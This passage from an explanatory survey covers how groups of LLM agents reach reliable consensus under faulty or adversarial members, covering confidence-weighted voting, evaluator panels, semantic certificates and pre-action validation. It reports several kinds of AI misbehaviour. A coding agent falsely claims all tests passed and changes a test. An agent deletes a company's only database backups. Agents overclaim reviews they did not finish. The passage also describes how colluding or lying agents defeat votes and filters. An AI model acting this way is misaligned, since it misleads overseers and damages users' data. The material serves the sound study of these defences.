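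Discussion is worthwhile when the agents know different things. In one task in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), four agents each had a private fact relevant to a staffing decision, and code took the median of their estimates. When the agents exchanged explanations, 220 of 240 groups ended with an accurate median and estimates close together, compared with 8 of 240 when they exchanged only numbers.

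Models and code can also share the work. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models assess a patient's notes and reconsider after reading each other's reasoning, while ordinary functions count the rounds and choose the final result. A fixed stopping rule is useful here because *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents often revise their answers after reading those of others, so an apparent agreement may not last. Coding agents can also search for new consensus protocols, which then run as programs, as in *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026).

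The code also needs a rule that suits accounts of past actions. If the harnesses in the web-shop example trimmed the three reports on the last test run (40, 40 and 39) with $f=1$, everyone would record 40, the same false figure that a majority vote gives. Trimming works for choosing among equally good numbers or combining sensor readings scattered around a true value. For reports about a single event, it is better to keep a list with one entry per participant, as in interactive consistency.

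## Groups of language models that must find the right answer

Agents that only need to agree on some number between 0 and 50 succeed as soon as they all choose the same one, but agents solving a maths problem or judging a proposed change to a system can agree and still be wrong. Three protocols from 2025 and 2026 try to get a group to the right answer even when some members are faulty. Most of the tests use numbers or multiple-choice options because software can easily tell whether two such answers match, which is much harder with free text.

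### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose CP-WBFT, short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question, and its answer gets a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its answer with those of its neighbours in the network and switches to a neighbour's answer if that one has a higher confidence.
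3. The system groups identical answers and picks the group with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose one agent answers 35 with a confidence of 0.9, and six answer 30 with a confidence of 0.6 each. If the system added up the confidences, 30 would win by 3.6 to 0.9. Since it compares averages, 35 wins. (If everyone can see everyone else's answer, the six will already have switched to 35 in the second step.)

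The simpler way to get the confidence is to prompt the model to state it. Alternatively, a small classifier can estimate it from the model's internal activations, averaged over the words of the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on answers they knew to be right or wrong, and it judged about 85% of new maths answers correctly.

They then tested groups of seven agents, six of them "Byzantine". The classifier version chose the right answer to all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions in every network they tried. The version that used stated confidence got 90% to 100% on the maths questions but only 20% to 40% on the safety questions, which test whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

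### Why six faulty agents out of seven were not too many

Six out of seven is 85.7%, while the classical bound $n \geq 3f+1$ allows only two faulty participants out of seven. The two results concern different problems, so they don't conflict.

The classical bound is about agreement among the non-faulty participants. When six of seven agents are faulty, that agreement is trivial because only one non-faulty agent is left. Zheng and colleagues instead count a round as a success if the system picks the correct answer. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, rounds counted as successes even though only two of the seven agents held the right answer at the end.

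The simulated faults were also mild, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the classifier version, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the other six on its predecessor, Llama 3. Zheng and colleagues picked questions that the stronger model tends to get right and the weaker one wrong. In the version with stated confidence, the weaker model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that version's fully connected network, 70% of the agents' first maths answers were right, or nearly five out of seven, so a plain majority vote would often have been enough.

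Ten questions are also a very small sample, because a method that answers 75% of questions correctly would get all ten right in about one test out of eighteen.

The most important difference is whether anyone can check the answer. Suppose six agents claim that 391 is prime and the seventh answers that it is 17 × 23. Anyone can multiply the factors, so one honest agent is enough, however many are faulty. The classical bound applies when participants must rely on each other's reports of a value, such as a sensor reading. The classifier is a rough substitute for a check because it gives some evidence of whether an answer is right without relying on how many agents support it.

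This works only if the confidence is genuine. An operator who runs all seven models can read their activations, but an agent on somebody else's computer can send any number. Since the rule lets one confident agent prevail over six others, a dishonest agent can override the group by claiming a confidence of 1.0.

### Combining the scores of several evaluators

DecentLLMs, which Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, ignores what agents claim about their own answers. It divides them into workers, which answer the question, and evaluators, which score the answers:

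1. The user sends the question to all workers, and each answers independently.
2. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators send each other their scores, using a broadcast method that ensures they all receive the same ones.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer into one robust score and picks the answer with the highest.

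DecentLLMs has no leader. In earlier systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so a series of faulty leaders can repeatedly delay the decision. The evaluators in DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to decide, regardless of how many agents were faulty.

Faulty agents may collude and send anything, including conflicting messages. Jo and Park assume that most workers and most evaluators are honest, that agents sign their messages, and that messages arrive within a known time. Signatures and a known time limit remove the classical requirement that two thirds of the participants be honest.

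DecentLLMs combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In a simplified example with two criteria, three honest evaluators score a good answer (18, 14), (14, 18) and (17, 17), and a dishonest one scores it (0, 0). The geometric median is (16, 16), where the line from (0, 0) to (17, 17) crosses the line between the other two points. Any other point is off at least one of these lines, so its total distance is larger.

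Now suppose that the honest evaluators give a worse answer (10, 14), (14, 10) and (11, 11), and the dishonest one gives it (20, 20). The same construction gives (12, 12). The two ways of combining the scores lead to different choices:

| | Good answer | Worse answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (12.25, 12.25) | (13.75, 13.75) | worse answer |
| Geometric median | (16, 16) | (12, 12) | good answer |

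In one of Jo and Park's tests, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of colluding ones, which gave full marks to a manipulated answer and zero to all the others. The system still picked a correct answer with six colluders, but it picked the manipulated one with seven, a minority of the fifteen evaluators. A large minority can win when there are several criteria because the colluders all give identical scores. Each evaluator in effect pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force. The colluders' seven pulls add up fully, while the honest evaluators' eight partly cancel out because they point in slightly different directions.

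A simpler rule, taking the ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores, would have done better in this case. Every honest evaluator gave the best answer at least 66 out of 100 and the manipulated answer at most 39. With seven colluders, the medians would have been 66 and 39.

On 100 multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. Jo and Park estimated the two lower scores without running those methods. They assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, which makes leader-based voting look worse than it would usually be. The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, were also much stronger than most of the workers, so some of the gain may come from using them.

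### Letting each agent check its neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do without separate evaluators. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent scores the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and asks its own model how likely the answer is to be correct.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs in the same way.
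3. From the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, it drops up to $f$, starting with the lowest.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for a revised answer, which may be the old one.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for six rounds. With seven agents, this takes 91 model calls per question.

Here $f$ is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Lee and colleagues count agents as Byzantine even if they follow the protocol but make mistakes. The network must also have enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $f+1$ or more neighbours outside its group. In a fully connected network of seven agents, the smaller of two separate groups has at most three members, and each member has at least four neighbours outside the group. The condition therefore holds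 for $f=3$.

This guarantees that filtering never cuts the network into isolated parts, and that a reliable agent keeps only answers it scores at least as high as the worst answer from any reliable agent. The second guarantee covers only scores, so a wrong answer that looks convincing can still get through.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the version of CP-WBFT that relies on stated confidence. The adversaries replayed stored answers from a weak model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The first three tests below had four strong agents, two weak agents and one adversary, and the last had four strong agents and three adversaries. All the networks were fully connected.

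| Test | Strong model | Strong agents' first answers, before SAC | Group's answer, CP-WBFT | Group's answer, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, a maths contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, a maths contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

One lying agent was enough to ruin the confidence-based vote, but this attack could hardly harm SAC, which ignores stated confidence. The adversaries did not try to write convincing false solutions, which would have been a harder test of SAC's scoring.

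SAC mostly preserved what the strong agents already knew, and its groups did about as well as one strong agent working alone. In the last test, exchanging answers made the results worse. Four of the seven agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four had solved every problem before the first exchange, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Exchanging answers did help smaller open models on 500 maths problems, raising the strong agents' scores from 68% to 72% and the weak agents' from 42% to 55%.

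Lee and colleagues say SAC's main weakness is an overconfident agent. If the agent gives its own wrong answer a high score and correct answers low scores, it will filter out the information that could correct it.

### Validators that follow every rule and are wrong

DecentLLMs relies on most evaluators recognising a good answer, and SAC relies on each agent doing so. Jo and Park's results show that this can fail even when the evaluators are honest. One wrong answer got a robust score of 83, while a correct one got 56. Two evaluators from different companies, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-32B, gave the wrong answer 100 out of 100.

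*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) calls such a mistake an *epistemic fault*. The participant follows the protocol, answers on time, and never signs two conflicting statements, but its judgement is wrong. In the paper's example, an operator proposes to give a service account write access to a live system that it could previously only read. Several language models review the request as validators, and enough of them approve it to produce a valid certificate, although the change breaks a rule that separates two parts of the system.

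In their first proof, He and Yu consider a group with no Byzantine members in which enough validators approve the same bad change. All signatures are genuine, no member contradicts itself, and the group agrees, so the certificate is valid even though the change is bad. No rule that only counts signatures can prevent this, because the same signatures could appear under a good change.

To get a guarantee, they add two quantities to the usual bound $f$ on Byzantine members. Let $e$ be the largest number of rule-following validators that will approve the same bad change, and $u$ the largest number that will fail to approve a good one. Each limit holds only with some chosen probability, such as 99%. If a certificate needs $q$ signatures, three conditions must hold:

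$$q > f+e, \qquad q > \frac{n+f}{2}, \qquad q \leq n-f-u.$$

The first condition stops bad changes from getting a certificate, the second prevents two conflicting certificates, and the third lets good changes through. The second does not contain $e$ because validators that are merely mistaken don't sign conflicting statements.

With ten validators, $f=1$, $e=5$ and $u=2$, only a threshold of seven signatures works. If $e$ rises to 6, no threshold works. A bad change could then get seven signatures, so certificates would need eight, but a good change is guaranteed only seven. If all the validators run the same model and may all fail at once, $e$ equals $n-f$, and certificates would need more than $n$ signatures, however many copies of the model are added.

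Finding $e$ is difficult. He and Yu propose testing the whole committee on cases with known answers, and repeating the tests every 30 days or whenever a model changes. Testing validators in pairs isn't enough. Suppose three validators are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are independent. If the number of wrong validators is always even (0 or 2), they never all fail together, but if it is always odd (1 or 3), they all fail together a quarter of the time. Tests of single validators and pairs would show the same error rates in both cases.

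### How much shared errors matter

Suppose five models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the group goes with the majority on yes-or-no questions. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three models happen to be wrong together:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086.$$

If five models are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

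Real groups lie in between. Suppose all five models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and each errs independently on about 5.3% of the rest, so that each is still wrong on 10% overall. The majority is then wrong on 5.1% of questions. A majority vote of a hundred such models would still be wrong on 5%, because they would all get those same questions wrong.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor from a model in which a shared random factor influences all the errors. With unlimited models, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority errs with probability

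$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.1)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ measures how strongly the shared factor links the models. For $\rho = 0.5$ this comes to about 3.5%.

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes a group is worth. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for $n$ votes with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs:

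$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) stresses this limit for panels of language models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. By the formula above, 2.2 votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.39, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent votes.

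### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistake. It compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

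Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when their companies and architectures differed. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The suppliers' names are therefore a poor guide to whether models fail independently.

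Shared errors also affect models that check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared wrong answers as correct. It overrated models from its own company most. An agent in SAC that scores its neighbours' answers with its own model may well have the same bias.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best one alone:

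| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models is right | 98.4% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What diversity and outside checks achieve

Supporters of voting reply that a group can be made up of models that fail differently, and the leaderboard data partly support them. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Mixing suppliers and architectures should therefore help, though most of the overlap in wrong answers remains. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing validators by how often they have failed together as well as by model family. He and Yu similarly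 count diversity as a benefit only if it measurably lowers $e$ or $u$.

Selecting a committee of models for diversity may mean selecting weaker models. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that accurate models tend to agree and to fail together, so a measure of diversity may partly reflect how capable the models are.

Voting can also work when agents fail on the same problem, if their wrong answers differ. Suppose three of seven agents answer a maths problem correctly with 35, and the others answer 28, 30, 33 and 42. Then 35 wins, although most agents are wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* uses this effect to explain why voting often succeeds on open-ended problems. The effect doesn't help validators that can only approve or reject, because all those that wrongly approve give the same answer.

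The case for outside checks is stronger. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a perfect check of each answer would have raised the group's score from 84.3% to 98.4%. No such check exists for most legal questions, but a program can test a piece of code, and anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting votes. However, a language model that examines the reasoning may make the same errors as the models it is checking.

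When models check an account of past actions, sharing the same evidence can matter more than sharing the same training. Suppose the company in the web-shop example gives five models from five suppliers the coding agent's summary and asks each to confirm that all 40 tests passed. All five will probably confirm it, since nothing they have contradicts it. To check the claim, they would need the test tool's record or another run of the tests on the same version of the code.

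## Certifying that agents agree in meaning

Suppose three agents in the web-shop job each write a sentence about the last test run. One writes "39 of 40 tests passed", another "all tests but one passed", and the third "one test still fails". All three are right, but a classical protocol compares bytes, so it treats the sentences as three different values. None gets enough signatures for a quorum certificate.

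The agents could vote on a label such as "not finished" and sign that instead. The certificate would then show what they concluded, but not why. If some think the code is faulty and others think the test server crashed, they would all sign the same label. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol that also certifies the reasoning, but they measured little benefit from this for free text.

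### How the protocol works

The protocol is called Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment (H-CSC). In the main experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, judge whether evidence supports a claim about the climate. At most $f = 2$ agents are faulty, so a certificate needs $2f+1 = 5$ signatures. Each agent submits a proposal with five fields: a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), a confidence, the numbers of the evidence items it cites, a rationale in prose, and a one-line claim.

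H-CSC relies on a broadcast method that delivers the same proposals to all honest agents. Each of them then does the same calculation:

1. It writes every proposal in a standard format and runs it through a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings should give vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle between two vectors serves as the distance between the texts.
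2. It groups the proposals by verdict and takes the largest group. If this has fewer than five members, the round ends without a result.
3. Within the group, it looks for a core of at least five proposals that all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one of them.
4. If there is a core, it computes the geometric median of the core's vectors, rounds it, and hashes it together with the verdict, the round number and the settings. The agents sign this hash, called the digest.

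A round can end in three ways. In a *semantic commit*, the agents find a core and sign its summary. In a *verdict commit*, they find no core, but one verdict leads by at least one vote, so they sign only the verdict and the vote counts. In an *abort*, they sign nothing, or too few of them sign.

On 50 tasks, 74% of rounds ended in a semantic commit, 16% in a verdict commit and 10% in an abort. When the adversaries could read the honest proposals before writing their own, the figures were 72%, 20% and 8%. An earlier version committed in only about half of the rounds. It looked for a core among all the proposals at once, used a stricter radius and had no verdict commit to fall back on.

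### From one summary to one digest

The agents' sentences can differ. All honest agents calculate one summary from the same ten proposals, so they should get the same result. However, different hardware or software can change the last digits of a number, and a hash changes completely if a single digit differs. H-CSC therefore rounds every number in the summary before hashing it. With a step of 0.01, for example, 0.1231 and 0.1232 both become 0.12.

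Rounding fails when two nearly equal numbers lie on either side of a boundary. With the same step, 0.12499 becomes 0.12 but 0.12501 becomes 0.13. If a number differs by $\delta$ between two machines and the step is $\eta$, this happens with a probability of about $\delta/\eta$. The summary contains hundreds of numbers, and all of them have to match, so the digests agree with probability

$$\prod_k \left(1 - \frac{\delta_k}{\eta}\right).$$

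H-CSC uses a rounding step of $10^{-6}$. When Xu and colleagues encoded the same texts again, some numbers differed by up to $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$. They estimate that even if the average difference were only $10^{-8}$, two machines would get the same digest in about one round out of 2,000. A step of 0.01 would raise this to about 97% of rounds, but the rounding could then move the summary by up to 0.139 radians, a fifth of the permitted radius.

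Mismatched digests can delay a certificate, but they can also allow two conflicting ones. In a group of ten, two sets of five signers may have no member in common, so overlap between the sets doesn't rule out a conflict as it does when a certificate needs three signatures out of four. H-CSC relies instead on every honest agent calculating the same digest and signing only once per round. If rounding gave four honest agents one digest and the other four another, a single adversary could sign both and complete two certificates.

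### Why the meaning test adds no rounds

A simpler alternative to H-CSC is a certified majority vote, in which the agents sign only the verdict. If the company wants a guarantee that a majority of the honest agents chose the certified verdict, that verdict must lead by more than $f$ votes, which here means at least three. Even if both adversaries voted for it, it would still lead by at least one vote without them.

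H-CSC can give the same guarantee if the core has more than $(n+f)/2$ members, which here means at least seven. At least five of the seven are honest, and at most three honest agents are outside the core, so most honest agents share the core's verdict.

The *containment lemma* connects these two conditions. All members of a core $C$ have the same verdict, and at most $n-|C|$ agents have a different one. The verdict's lead is therefore at least

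$$|C| - (n-|C|) = 2|C| - n > (n+f) - n = f.$$

A core of seven leaves at most three votes for anything else, so it leads by at least four. So whenever the core is large enough for the guarantee, a certified majority vote also provides it. When both protocols have to meet this standard, H-CSC can't have higher coverage, meaning it can't commit in more rounds. On the 50 tasks, both protocols committed on exactly the same tasks. Each committed in 72% of rounds, or 64% when the adversaries could read the honest proposals first.

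The lemma shows that a larger experiment wouldn't reveal a difference either, though H-CSC can still provide a more informative certificate. The lemma also assumes that the protocol can't tell which proposals are corrupt. A protocol that could reliably recognise corrupt proposals from their text might commit safely with a smaller lead, so it matters how well the meaning test recognises them.

### A tie that two adversaries could win

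While checking H-CSC, Xu and colleagues found a flaw in it. On one of the 50 tasks, five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Both adversaries voted "support", which tied the vote at 5 to 5. The published rule for ties puts "support" first, so the agents treated the "support" group as the largest. Its five proposals were close enough together to form a core, which led to a semantic commit for the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. The certificate was valid even though two of the core's five members were adversaries.

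The protocol required a lead of one vote for a verdict commit but had no such requirement for a semantic commit. The repair takes four lines of code and applies the requirement to both. A larger required lead gives more protection but leads to fewer commits:

| Required lead | Rounds with a commit | Same, if adversaries read the honest proposals first |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 90% | 92% |
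| 1 vote | 88% | 92% |
| 2 votes | 86% | 84% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 64% |

Requiring a lead of one vote removes the wrong commit from the experiment, but the repaired protocol still doesn't guarantee the right verdict. Suppose four honest agents vote "insufficient", three vote "support" and one votes "refute". If both adversaries vote "support", that verdict wins 5 to 4. A required lead of two would stop this commit, but the adversaries could still decide between two verdicts tied among the honest agents. Only a required lead of three gives the full guarantee, and with that lead H-CSC commits in the same rounds as the certified majority vote.

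### Corrupt reasoning behind the right verdict

The adversaries in the first experiment were told to choose a different verdict from most honest agents. This usually put them in a different group before anyone compared texts, so they could hardly test the comparison of meanings. The team therefore created attacks that kept the honest verdict and cited only real evidence, but changed the reasoning. Some attacks altered the scope of the reasoning, such as the period or the strength of a cause. In the web-shop example, this would be like changing "39 of 40 tests passed on the second run" to "39 of 40 tests passed on every run". Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence didn't support.

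In a pilot with 10 tasks and 40 attacks, between 70% and 100% of each type of attack got into the core, and all 10 rounds ended with a commit that included corrupt reasoning. One reason was a programming shortcut. The software accepted any chain of proposals in which each was within 0.65 radians of the next, so a corrupt proposal could get in by being close to an honest one.

The main reason was that honest agents' texts differ so much. Xu and colleagues measured the distance from each of 80 honest proposals in these tasks to the centre of the other honest ones. The median distance was 0.528 radians, within the permitted radius of 0.65, but the 90th percentile was 0.992. For corrupt proposals, the median distance ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 radians, depending on the type of attack. A radius large enough to include 90% of the honest proposals would therefore also include most of the corrupt ones.

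*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) defines a similar quantity for edits to a single text $x$, the "selective gap":

$$\Delta^2(x) = R_{\text{sig}}^2(x) - R_{\text{inv}}^2(x).$$

Here $R_{\text{sig}}$ is the distance to the nearest edit that changes the meaning, and $R_{\text{inv}}$ is the distance to the farthest edit that keeps it. A radius can separate the two kinds of edit only if the gap $R_{\text{sig}} - R_{\text{inv}}$ is positive. For the proposals in H-CSC, the corresponding gap is clearly negative.

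Reducing the radius from 0.85 to 0.45 radians raised the share of attacks that ended up in a certified group from 85% to 100%. With a smaller radius, the agents found a core less often, so they more often fell back on a verdict commit, which accepts every agent with the leading verdict.

A tight core was also not useful evidence that the verdict was right. The closeness of the texts predicted worse than chance whether the certified verdict matched that of most honest agents, while the size of the lead predicted this better than chance.

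### Counting shared words

The team then compared the encoder with other ways of detecting corrupt proposals. The simplest counts shared words. It collects the words that appear in more than half of the other proposals and compares this set, $B$, with the set of words in the proposal under test, $A$:

$$\text{suspicion} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The fraction is the number of words in both sets divided by the number of words in either. A proposal that uses exactly the common words scores 0, and one that uses none of them scores 1.

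The team compared such tests using a standard measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen corrupt proposal a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

The first three rows of the table come from 200 attacks and 400 honest proposals on 50 tasks. The last row comes from 40 attacks and 40 honest proposals on 10 tasks. Each range covers plain attacks and attacks by adversaries told to imitate the honest agents' style.

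| Test | AUROC, altered scope | AUROC, replaced reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 0.621–0.631 | 0.724–0.744 |
| Shared words | 0.865–0.900 | 0.963–0.982 |
| Shared evidence numbers | 0.565–0.569 | 0.552–0.614 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.775–0.807 | 0.859–0.877 |

If each test is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest proposals, counting words catches 38% to 80% of the attacks, depending on their type, while the encoder catches 0% to 8%. Developers train encoders to ignore differences in wording and respond to topic and stance. These attacks keep the topic and stance but change a few important words, so word counts reflect changes that the encoder largely ignores.

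Counting words also gives exactly the same result on every machine, so it avoids the rounding problem. But it doesn't capture how the words relate. "39 passed and 1 failed" and "1 passed and 39 failed" contain the same words, so an adversary could reverse the result without being detected. The team didn't test attacks of this kind and calls its ranking provisional until somebody does. The word count also can't detect a false claim that most of the agents share.

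The results of Xu and colleagues support their conclusion that distances between embeddings (the encoder's vectors) are not enough to filter free text when honest agents differ this much. At one point they also conclude that no filter can work on such text, but their own word count contradicts this, since it caught up to 80% of one type of attack.

### A stricter output format

In a further test, the team kept the tasks, the model and the encoder the same and varied only what the agents were allowed to write. One format was free prose, and another had fixed slots for items such as the key quantity and the scope. In the third, the agents answered a question about the evidence in at most six words. Each format had 64 honest and 16 corrupt proposals on 8 tasks. The table gives distances from the honest centre in radians:

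| Format | Honest, median | Honest, 90th percentile | Corrupt, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed slots | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answers | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

With short answers, the typical honest distance fell to about a twentieth of its value for prose, while the corrupt proposals stayed as far away as before. A radius of 0.5 would then keep over 90% of honest proposals and exclude most corrupt ones. Fixed slots made much less difference than short answers did.

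The attacks in this test were cruder than the earlier ones, which makes all three formats look better than they are. The agents also hardly need an encoder when the honest answers are almost identical strings, because they can compare the strings directly.

### What an auditor can do with the summary alone

A certified summary may help an auditor who cannot get the signed proposals, for example because the company had to delete personal data or because the proposals belong to another organisation. If somebody tells this auditor what the agents concluded and why, the auditor can encode the statement and measure its distance from the certified summary. The signatures ensure that nobody has replaced the summary in the meantime. An auditor who has all the signed proposals can recalculate the summary, so the certified version adds nothing.

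Xu and colleagues tested this with 350 statements about the 50 tasks. Of these, 150 were faithful paraphrases or syntheses, and 200 had the right verdict but corrupt reasoning. The certified summary separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.741 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.79). An ordinary hash of the proposals scored 0.500. A hash can only show whether two texts are identical, so the faithful statements failed along with the corrupt ones. A certificate for the verdict alone also scored 0.500, because all the statements had the right verdict.

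An AUROC of 0.741 is too low for the auditor to rely on. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test catches 21% of the corrupt statements. If 50 out of 1,000 statements were corrupt, it would flag about 10 of them along with about 48 faithful ones, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. The test was better at detecting replaced reasoning (AUROC 0.770) than altered scope (0.617).

Here the encoder did better than a compact summary of the proposals' words, which reached at most 0.642. Many of the faithful paraphrases were deliberately worded differently from the original, so a word count often misclassified them as corrupt. The better method therefore depends on whether honest texts share their wording.

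### Approving one text instead of comparing many

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes a system that decides whether an agent may change a company's cloud infrastructure. The system has several agents judge a single text, which avoids the problem of different wordings. In one example, an agent has to free disk space and finds a folder called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and decides to delete the contents, which are the only copies from which the company could restore its database. Ordinary access controls would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid.

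Under this system, the agent can't run the command itself. It submits a structured request that lists the resources, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, together with the evidence it used. Two, four or seven validators, depending on the risk, examine the request. They are language models with different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, and they have no power to change anything. Each signs a vote that includes the hashes of the request and the evidence, so nobody can reuse the vote for another request. The request passes if

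$$\sum_{i\ \text{approves}} w_i c_i \geq \tau,$$

where $w_i$ is the validator's weight in this field, $c_i$ is a confidence that the system calculates from evidence such as the validator's past accuracy, and $\tau$ rises with the risk. Validators in critical roles can also veto the request. A separate program, the gate, checks the votes and then carries out the change.

Every vote refers to the same request by its hash, so the gate doesn't have to compare different wordings. Voters can give different reasons for approving, and nobody has to establish whether those reasons agree. The certificate therefore shows less than a semantic commit is meant to show, but it is already useful because, if the gate works correctly, no change goes ahead without enough valid votes. The developers don't claim that every approved change is safe.

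The developers tested the system on 500 synthetic scenarios that they wrote and labelled themselves. On scenarios held back for testing, an agent that checked its own plan approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel of validators running on one model approved 21.0%. The full system approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones. When the developers simulated validators whose errors were fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

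These votes come before the action, so they don't show what happened next. The deletion may fail halfway or remove more files than planned. But agents could use the same method for a report written afterwards. One agent would draft it, and the others would sign the draft or refuse.

### Fields and prose in a report of actions

Most of what an outsider needs to know about a past action fits into fixed fields, which makes it easier to certify than the reasoning behind a verdict. For the last test run in the web-shop job, the fields might be:

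| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | test run |
| Run number | 2 |
| Code version | hash of the tested files |
| Tests passed | 39 |
| Tests failed | 1 |
| Tests skipped | 0 |

Agents that have the same information and follow the same rules will now produce the same bytes, so an ordinary quorum certificate is enough. Comparing the fields also catches changes that the other tests miss. If somebody swaps the 39 and the 1, two fields differ even though the words are the same. The claim "39 of 40 tests passed on every run" no longer fits in the report, because each entry covers a single run.

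The rules must cover small details, since "200 euros" and "200.00 EUR" have different hashes. H-CSC's standard format sorts the evidence numbers, writes the confidence with two decimals, removes extra spaces, and produces an error if a required field is missing. The agents also need the same definition of each field. If one agent counts a skipped test as passed and another doesn't, their reports will differ even though both observed the same run.

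A report format with room for only one test run would leave out the first run, no matter how many agents signed the report. The format should therefore require a separate entry for each run.

Explanations, such as why the coding agent changed a test, still need prose, and each agent can sign its own. The certificate for the fields should not cover them, because readers might take the other agents' signatures as agreement with the explanations.

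## Checking the record that an agent's own software writes

Before agents can sign an entry such as "39 of 40 tests passed", somebody has to find out what happened. An auditor can ask the agent or read the record that its harness wrote during the run. Agents often give false accounts of their own work, so the record is the better source. But an outsider who has only that record can't check it either.

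### How often agents misreport their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had agents running on twelve models review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent ended by claiming to have read everything. In 27.5% it didn't mention that it had left files unread, and in 19.6% it admitted this.

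Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates come from only five scenarios, which the team made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

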